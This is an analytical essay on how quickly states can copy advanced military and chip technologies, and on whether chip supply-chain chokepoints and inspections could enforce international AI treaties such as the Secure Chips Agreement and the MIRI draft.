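The political scientist Michael Horowitz had written that specific technologies are not hard to copy and that links with commercial industry could make military ones easier to reverse engineer. Gilli and Gilli quote him as an example of the view they reject. He and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged their article in the same journal, and the exchange appeared in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

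Another critic, Robert Farley, questioned the choice of cases in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had the idea before Britain but built their ships more slowly. Stealth required new research. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons are a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If he is right, the comparison reflects the difference between recombining known parts and inventing new ones, as well as the difference between two centuries.

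Farley also pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat, in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, that second place may be worth little when aircraft have to hide from an opponent's sensors, because a small defect can reveal them and the sensors keep improving. They also noted that stealth had spread slowly, although a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962 and the first stealth fighter entered service in 1987.

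That reply is convincing about fighters, but the original article's two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial power. Its Krupp works made six-inch armour about as good as eight-inch British armour, and its chemical industry made better propellants. China in the late 1990s could build only aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in outcome must come from how far behind each country started, and two cases aren't enough to separate that from the effect of complexity.

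### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

Over the next seven years, China made more progress on the WS-15 engine than the article suggested it would. In 2017, state television said the J-20 fighter would widely use the engine by 2020, but China missed that date, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China's W-15 engine to power J-20 stealth fighter jet nearing completion?* The engine first flew on a J-20 in early 2022. In 2023, an official at its maker called it ready for mass production, as Kadidal and Narayanan reported in *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*.

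In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A with WS-15 engines, in the yellow primer that usually marks a newly built aircraft (Army Recognition, *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*). By March the aircraft seemed to be in its final tests before delivery, according to EurAsian Times (2026), which also quotes an expert on how hard the turbine blades are to make in quantity. Another Chinese engine, the WS20, appears ready to replace Russian engines on a large transport aircraft (Kadidal and Narayanan, *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service*).

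China has also built the J-20 itself in large numbers. Ground News' *Are China's J-20A stealth fighters now updated with high-thrust WS-15 engines?* cites tallies of more than 300 by late 2025, while the United States stopped after fewer than 200 F-22s.

These developments fit the claim that imitation is slow, and Gilli and Gilli never said that China was bound to fail. But despite the engine's problems in 2018, China built it within eight years. That does not establish parity with the United States. State television's benchmark for the WS-15 was the engine of the F-22, which entered service in 2005, and both countries are now developing newer fighters.

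### Does the comparison carry over to AI chips?

Gilli and Gilli's two conditions fit some steps of chipmaking much better than others. EUV optics resemble fighter engines, since no civilian industry works to the same tolerances, but Chinese firms can practise etching, deposition and packaging on ordinary commercial chips. The article's claim that weapons makers can no longer learn from civilian production therefore does not apply to most of the chip supply chain. The engine case is a better guide to lithography than to the other steps, and it suggests decades of slow progress followed by success.

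Copiers in these cases also saved less time than one would expect. The Soviet bomb took four years, and the American one took three and a half. Boeing's B-29 first flew about two years after the army ordered prototypes, and the Tu-4 took 23 months. The J-20 and the F-22 each took about twenty years to enter service. Gordin notes that no later nuclear state has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

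Earlier copiers knew that the technology could work and often had the design, but they were poorer or less experienced than the originators, so they took roughly as long to develop it. If that held for EUV, China would be no faster than ASML was, and volume production would come in the early 2040s rather than the late 2030s. China could still be faster, since its industry is far stronger relative to the leaders than Soviet industry was in 1945.

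### The penalty for arriving late

The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American atomic bomb of 1945 and still got nearly everything it wanted. A bomb needs to work only once, and the design was just as destructive in 1949 as it had been in 1945. It remained dangerous even after more powerful weapons were developed.

Most other technologies lose value while the copier is working. Suppose that the leader's product doubles in performance every d years, and that a copier needs L years to reproduce the version on sale today. When the copy is ready, the leader is ahead by a factor of

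G = 2^(L/d)

If performance doubles every two years, a copy that takes four years to make trails the leading product by a factor of 4, one that takes ten years by a factor of 32, and one that takes twenty years by a factor of about 1,000. If performance doubles every ten years, a copy that takes twenty years trails by a factor of only 4. A slow copier therefore falls much further behind in memory chips than in aircraft engines, even if both take equally long to copy. This calculation assumes that the copier aims at today's product. A sensible copier aims ahead, but that requires original research and gives up part of the advantage of copying.

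How much a technological gap matters depends on what the product is for. A bomber has to survive the fighters of its own day, so the Tu-4 became nearly useless when jets arrived. An AI chip doesn't have to defeat a better one, and a state can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, as Huawei does. A state that needs a fixed amount of computing power can therefore tolerate a gap that would make a bomber useless, but one that wants to match its rivals' total computing power cannot, because that total grows as fast as their chips improve, and faster if they also buy more of them.

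### Famous cases are not a sample

We can't estimate the odds of success by counting famous cases, because dramatic outcomes attract more attention. Historians remember the Soviet bomb because it shocked Washington, and the East German chip because it came to stand for a failing economy. Few people outside the industry know that South Korean firms learned to make the purest hydrogen fluoride in about a year, or that Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV.

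A fair sample would start from a list that someone drew up before knowing the outcomes. CoCom's lists of embargoed goods, maintained for over four decades, would be a good source. A researcher could pick items at random and record whether Soviet-bloc factories ever made each one, in what quantity and how late. Until someone does this, the famous cases can disprove claims that something is impossible, as the Soviet bomb disproved forecasts that the American nuclear monopoly would last 20 years, but they can't show how often a determined state succeeds.

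Whether an attempt looks successful also depends on when it is assessed. The WS-15 jet engine looked like a failure in 2018 and like a late success by 2026. The East German chip has no later record because East Germany ceased to exist within two years of Honecker receiving his sample.

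## Whether hardware chokepoints can support international AI oversight

International oversight of AI can use the chip supply chain in two ways. Governments can refuse to sell accelerators, and the machines that make them, to states that reject the rules. They can also count accelerators as they leave the few factories that make them, and follow each one to a data centre that inspectors can visit. Refusal stops working once the excluded state makes enough accelerators of its own, even openly, but counting still works as long as those accelerators are counted too.

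### What the proposals need

Most proposals build on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which argues that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms because inspectors can find and count chips, governments can withhold them, and only a few companies can make them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Sastry's co-author Belfield, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An international agency would set safety rules for AI, and members would sell large quantities of advanced accelerators only to states the agency judged compliant. Belfield notes that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain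 have one to three. The controls would leave most of the chip industry alone, because only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a much stricter treaty, to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Inspectors would also follow new accelerators from the fabrication of their logic and memory dies through packaging to installation, and any factory they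 could not monitor would have to stop making them.

Under the draft treaty, members could normally sell each other accelerators, which last only a few years. But a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a state could import the machines, leave the treaty and go on making chips for many years.

Barnett (2026), who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should act before any treaty exists to keep the supply chain concentrated, in case they later decide to restrain AI. In the meantime, Barnett would have them sell chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections.

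In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, and asked how small a violation could be before each kind of measure failed. They separated three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and making sure monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

| Proposal | Use of the supply chain | What the chain has to be |
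|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Members withhold chips from states that break the rules | Slow to copy in the open |
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors count every new chip, and non-members get neither chips nor machines | Hard to copy in secret, and slow to copy for non-members |
| Barnett | Governments keep the chain narrow so that they can use it later | Slow to copy until a treaty exists, then hard to copy in secret |
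| Koopmanschap and Barten | Inspectors track new chips into monitored facilities | Hard to copy in secret, even in small volumes |

For these proposals to work, copying the supply chain must take longer than the treaty is meant to last, but it need not be impossible. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

### Building in the open

Refusal can no longer prevent China from doing any large training run. Among the four proposals for which Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit, the highest is 10²⁷ operations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed need 7.3 days for 10²² operations. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 117,000 H100s for 100 days. Huawei will make the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s this year, or about 120,000 if we count only the Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Ascends are less efficient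 than Nvidia's chips in large training runs, so the smaller number would probably not be enough for a 100-day run, but the larger one would. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need only 117 H100s for 100 days.

A ban on servicing China's Dutch scanners could still cut this output. Without such a ban, refusing to supply China limits how many large training runs its companies can do and probably keeps them behind American ones. That may be worth having, but it does not cap what anyone trains.

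Refusing supply looks much stronger against states with no chip industry. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers who might resent the rules. Either would have to build almost the whole supply chain from nothing, which the earlier estimates suggest could take decades. The Secure Chips Agreement would therefore most constrain the countries least able to build their own chips. It would constrain China least, and Belfield thinks China would probably not be a member.

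Critics also object that refusal gives the excluded state a reason to build its own supply chain. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create that incentive, and that a chips agreement would at least offer a way out of those controls. China's ambitions predate the controls. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China had long wanted to lead the world in chips and the machines that make them.

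The reply is sound about China's motives, but the offer also has to be credible. American rules on chip sales have changed direction several times since 2025, so a government would be unwise to close its own chip factories in return for a promise of access.

### Building in secret

If China joined a treaty, the question would be whether it, or any other member, could build a second supply chain without the others noticing. Scher and colleagues call the existing chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that building one covertly "appears very difficult", and Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret plant could not make frontier accelerators today. These are judgements, given without probabilities, and they are not fully independent, because two of the three come from MIRI and the third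 cites both.

A secret plant would not have to process many wafers. At the earlier yield figures, the good factory could make the logic dies for 117,000 H200s, which are as fast as H100s, from about 4,400 wafers. One of the Chinese immersion scanners in the earlier example could print 25,000 wafers a year. But the plant would still need clean rooms, roughly 40 kinds of tool, pure gases and chemicals, a DRAM line, a packaging line, and people to run them all.

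Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret plants to become feasible as the hardware needed for dangerous AI shrinks, since a plant could then be smaller and simpler. It could be smaller, but it might not be much simpler, because a factory that makes 400 wafers a year needs nearly the same types of machines as one that makes 4,000.

### Signs of a hidden plant

A hidden chip plant would leave several kinds of evidence.

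- Construction: satellites can photograph new factories and the power lines that serve them, and infrared images show the heat that they give off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a watch for new chip plants among the measures a treaty would need.
- Electricity: chip plants use a great deal of power around the clock, which shows in the records of the grid.
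- Purchases: few firms sell the specialised tools, spare parts and materials, and an unexplained buyer stands out. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how useful it would be to track raw materials, because many of them have uses outside AI.
- People: Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication. Inspectors could keep track of where they work and interview them, and whistleblowers could come forward.

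*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) stresses that no single method is foolproof, but that several together can cover one another's gaps. A supply chain that is slow to copy is also harder to copy in secret, because inspectors have more time to notice. If, for illustration, they had a one-in-five chance of noticing a secret project in any given year, they would find a five-year project 67 per cent of the time, a ten-year project 89 per cent and a fifteen-year project 96 per cent. This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same each year, but it would probably fall over time, because a project that has stayed hidden for five years is likely to be well hidden.

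The best evidence on how well inspections detect violations in practice comes from nuclear weapons treaties. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed three kinds of treaty and found that the strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failure. Under an earlier system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite these inspections, and governments then gave inspectors wider powers.

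Nuclear inspectors seldom found secret sites themselves. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies started the main investigations. In Iraq, the inspectors had exceptional powers because the country had lost the Gulf War. A treaty on chips would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, so smaller members would have to trust what those two countries chose to share.

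The absence of known failures also doesn't prove that there were none, because some violations may have gone undetected. Evidence from the chip industry is mixed. Reuters exposed China's secret EUV prototype in the year that engineers finished it, but TSMC, the most important chipmaker in the chain, made dies for Huawei without knowing who its customer was.

A member could also divert chips from a declared plant. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that inspectors check how many chips a plant makes and whether it makes only authorised designs. Scher and colleagues think accelerators are easy to recognise, partly because they have so much high-bandwidth memory. That was reasonable in 2025, but Huawei has since begun selling the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use ordinary memory, so the definition of an accelerator would need regular revision.

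### A bloc that already has the chain

Chokepoints could not constrain a bloc of the United States and the other main supplier states, because the bloc can already carry out nearly every step of chip production. If it left a treaty with China, it could resume production at once, while China would still lack EUV machines.

Scher and colleagues propose two measures that would bind such a bloc. The United States and China could jointly cap the number of accelerators made worldwide each year at about the level needed to replace old ones. The consent rule would also give China a veto over sales of chipmaking machines, including Dutch sales to American or South Korean factories. Both measures depend on inspectors and on the bloc's willingness to stay in the agreement, and the difficulty of making chips does not strengthen either one.

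They also discuss, and reject, a harsher option in which every state scraps its accelerators and dismantles the factories. A state that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Only this option would make the complexity of the supply chain a restraint on the states that built it. It would restrain them less than a newcomer, at least for some years, because they would still have the engineers. It would also end the legitimate use of AI chips, which Scher and colleagues want to protect.

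Without that option, China would have good reason to keep its own chip industry as insurance. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent supports inspections but is little evidence about chokepoints, since each superpower built its own weapons without relying on the other for parts.

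### The consent of the supplier states

The United States can't operate the chokepoints alone. Belfield says the current controls rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which cooperate because they share American worries about China and value their alliance with Washington. Belfield expects them to join a chips agreement for similar reasons. They also would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut their own rules and companies, as tax havens undercut other countries' taxes.

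Having so few governments to persuade is an advantage, but any one of them can do a lot of damage by refusing. If the Netherlands resumed sales of EUV machines, no other government could make up for it. The Dutch government has kept its ban on EUV exports to China, but it already opposes the MATCH Act, and a treaty would require more of it. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would initially sit on the governing council, so the Netherlands would have to let two foreign governments decide which customers ASML could serve. Other states could join later, and the supplier states would presumably insist on it.

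Taiwan is the hardest case because its factories make most of the world's accelerators, but Beijing does not recognise it as a state, so it could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues propose copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. This could work for inspections, but it would not settle what happens if China takes control of the island. That would give a member of the governing council the most important chip factories in the world.

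### Chips already sold

Production tracking covers only new chips, and Barnett considers it much easier than tracking chips that companies have already bought. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and a mix of small known companies and unknown buyers holds 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A state that had hidden an eighth of those could carry out the run of 10²⁷ operations if they were as fast as H100s.

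Data centres are harder to find than their owners. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers are unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or a hospital. With 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of a treaty to fail. They add that inspectors could not completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

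Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this weakens inspections aimed at large clusters, but should have less effect on whistleblower programmes or on records of each chip's successive owners. Such records would have to start when the chip is made, so they do little to help track existing chips.

A state that wants to train a model above a fixed limit can use old chips, since an H100 performs as many operations a second now as it did in 2022. Belfield argues that stockpiles matter little because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, but that applies to a company that wants to lead the market. Wear is a better reason to expect hidden stockpiles to matter less over time. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, a stockpile of a million would shrink to about 107,000 in ten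 years, and one of 10,000 to about 1,100.

### Replication time and the falling threshold

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the number falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues use 3, and note that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) reduced it by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold to prevent the same abilities, and a violator would need fewer chips each year.

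A worked example shows how this interacts with replication time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, or 117,000 H100s running for 100 days. Suppose also that a state has hidden 10,000 H100s, of which a fifth fail each year, and can get no more until it has copied the supply chain. The first two rows use invented rates to represent a treaty that slows research.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | H100s needed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | When the hidden chips become enough |
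|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 47,000 | 19,000 | 7,600 | Never |
| 1.5 times | 15,000 | 2,000 | 270 | After 13.5 years |
| 3 times | 480 | 2 | Under 1 | After 2.8 years |
| 60 times | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | After 8 months |

If algorithms improve threefold each year, replication time makes no difference, because the state can train the model on its hidden chips in less than three years, before it could copy the supply chain even if that took only five. If they improve 1.5 times a year, a state that can copy the chain in five or ten years gets new chips before its hidden ones are enough, so replication time determines when it can train the model. If copying takes 15 years, the hidden chips become sufficient first. At 1.2 times a year, the hidden chips are never enough, and the date depends entirely on replication time. Chokepoints that last 10 or 15 years are therefore valuable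 only to a treaty that also greatly slows algorithmic progress or leaves almost no chips unaccounted for.

The fastest rate, 60-fold a year, cannot last, because after 15 years it would shrink a run of 10²⁷ operations to about two. Even a threefold annual improvement is extrapolated from a few years in which companies spent heavily on research, and it could slow on its own. The example also assumes that the state learns of each improvement and can train efficiently on whatever chips it has.

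Scher and colleagues accept the difficulty and would restrict research on more efficient training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview them and watch for sudden changes of employer. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restriction to restrain AI for more than a few months. It would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and hard to verify for work that needs little equipment. Barnett points out that it would also work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. Belfield also acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would make the case for a chips agreement much weaker.

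### AI help with chip engineering

AI could also shorten replication time. Published experiments show gains at particular steps, but have not yet shown that AI speeds up the whole chain. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that their system arranged the blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human engineers who needed months. Other researchers have since disputed how much better it was than existing software. China is also further behind in some other parts of the chain than in design.

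Work on manufacturing processes is more relevant. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research had engineers and optimisation algorithms compete to find settings for a simulated etching process that met a target at the lowest experimental cost. Engineers did better early on, when there was little data, and algorithms did better at the final fine adjustments. When an expert started and an algorithm finished, the cost was half that of the expert alone. The study covered only one simulated process, and its algorithms were far less capable than current AI systems, so this result is a poor guide to what is possible now.

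The rest of the delay comes from physical work, such as processing trial wafers and polishing mirrors, which AI can speed up less. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, and thinking takes up a share f of the replication time, the new time is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

where T is the time without AI. Suppose that f is one half and that AI makes the thinking five times faster. Replication times of 5, 10 and 15 years then fall to 3, 6 and 9 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would only halve them. The share f is a guess, and better simulation could raise it by replacing some physical experiments.

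A cut-off state could benefit from an AI system good enough to help its engineers, even if its rivals had better ones. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models but restrict research on chip fabrication and more efficient chip designs. It does not spell out whether the restriction covers a country trying to reproduce what others can already make. Barnett also considers a new way to make chips without today's enormous factories, which looks unlikely soon because earlier manufacturing methods took decades to mature.

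### The autumn 2026 talks

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, though not yet about limits on hardware. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they set up a regular one, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump dislikes the term AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Both governments' announcements describe the dialogue's purpose in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater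 Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, so the two governments are discussing shared risks while the United States uses the chokepoints against China. The announcements don't commit either government to inspections, a compute threshold or a count of chips. An incident channel is useful without these measures, and it could help build the trust needed for them.

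### Whether mutual dependence could hold an agreement together

The United States and China can each restrict supplies that the other needs, as they did in a brief dispute over design software and rare earths in 2025. If a treaty left these dependencies in place, a state that broke it could expect to lose those supplies.

A simple formula shows what would determine the strength of that threat. If a cut-off costs a state c a year, if it needs R years to replace the lost supplies, and if it has stockpiled enough for S years, its loss is

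c × (R − S)

The threat of a supply cutoff is strongest for EUV machines, which a state cannot stockpile and might need ten years to replace. It is weak for gallium, because a state with a two-year stockpile would lose nothing if it could learn to produce its own in that time. Each side's threat weakens as the other builds replacements. Some of the damage would also come too late, because a violator that already has enough chips for one forbidden run can finish it before a shortage of new ones has any effect.

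Dependence on foreign suppliers can make an agreement harder to leave, but it cannot make both sides want one. A War on the Rocks article on AI verification similarly argues that inspections cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Dependence can also make an agreement less stable if each side fears that the other will cut it off first.

To preserve the threat of a supply cutoff, a treaty would have to stop each side from building what it now imports. Both governments are instead supporting domestic replacements.
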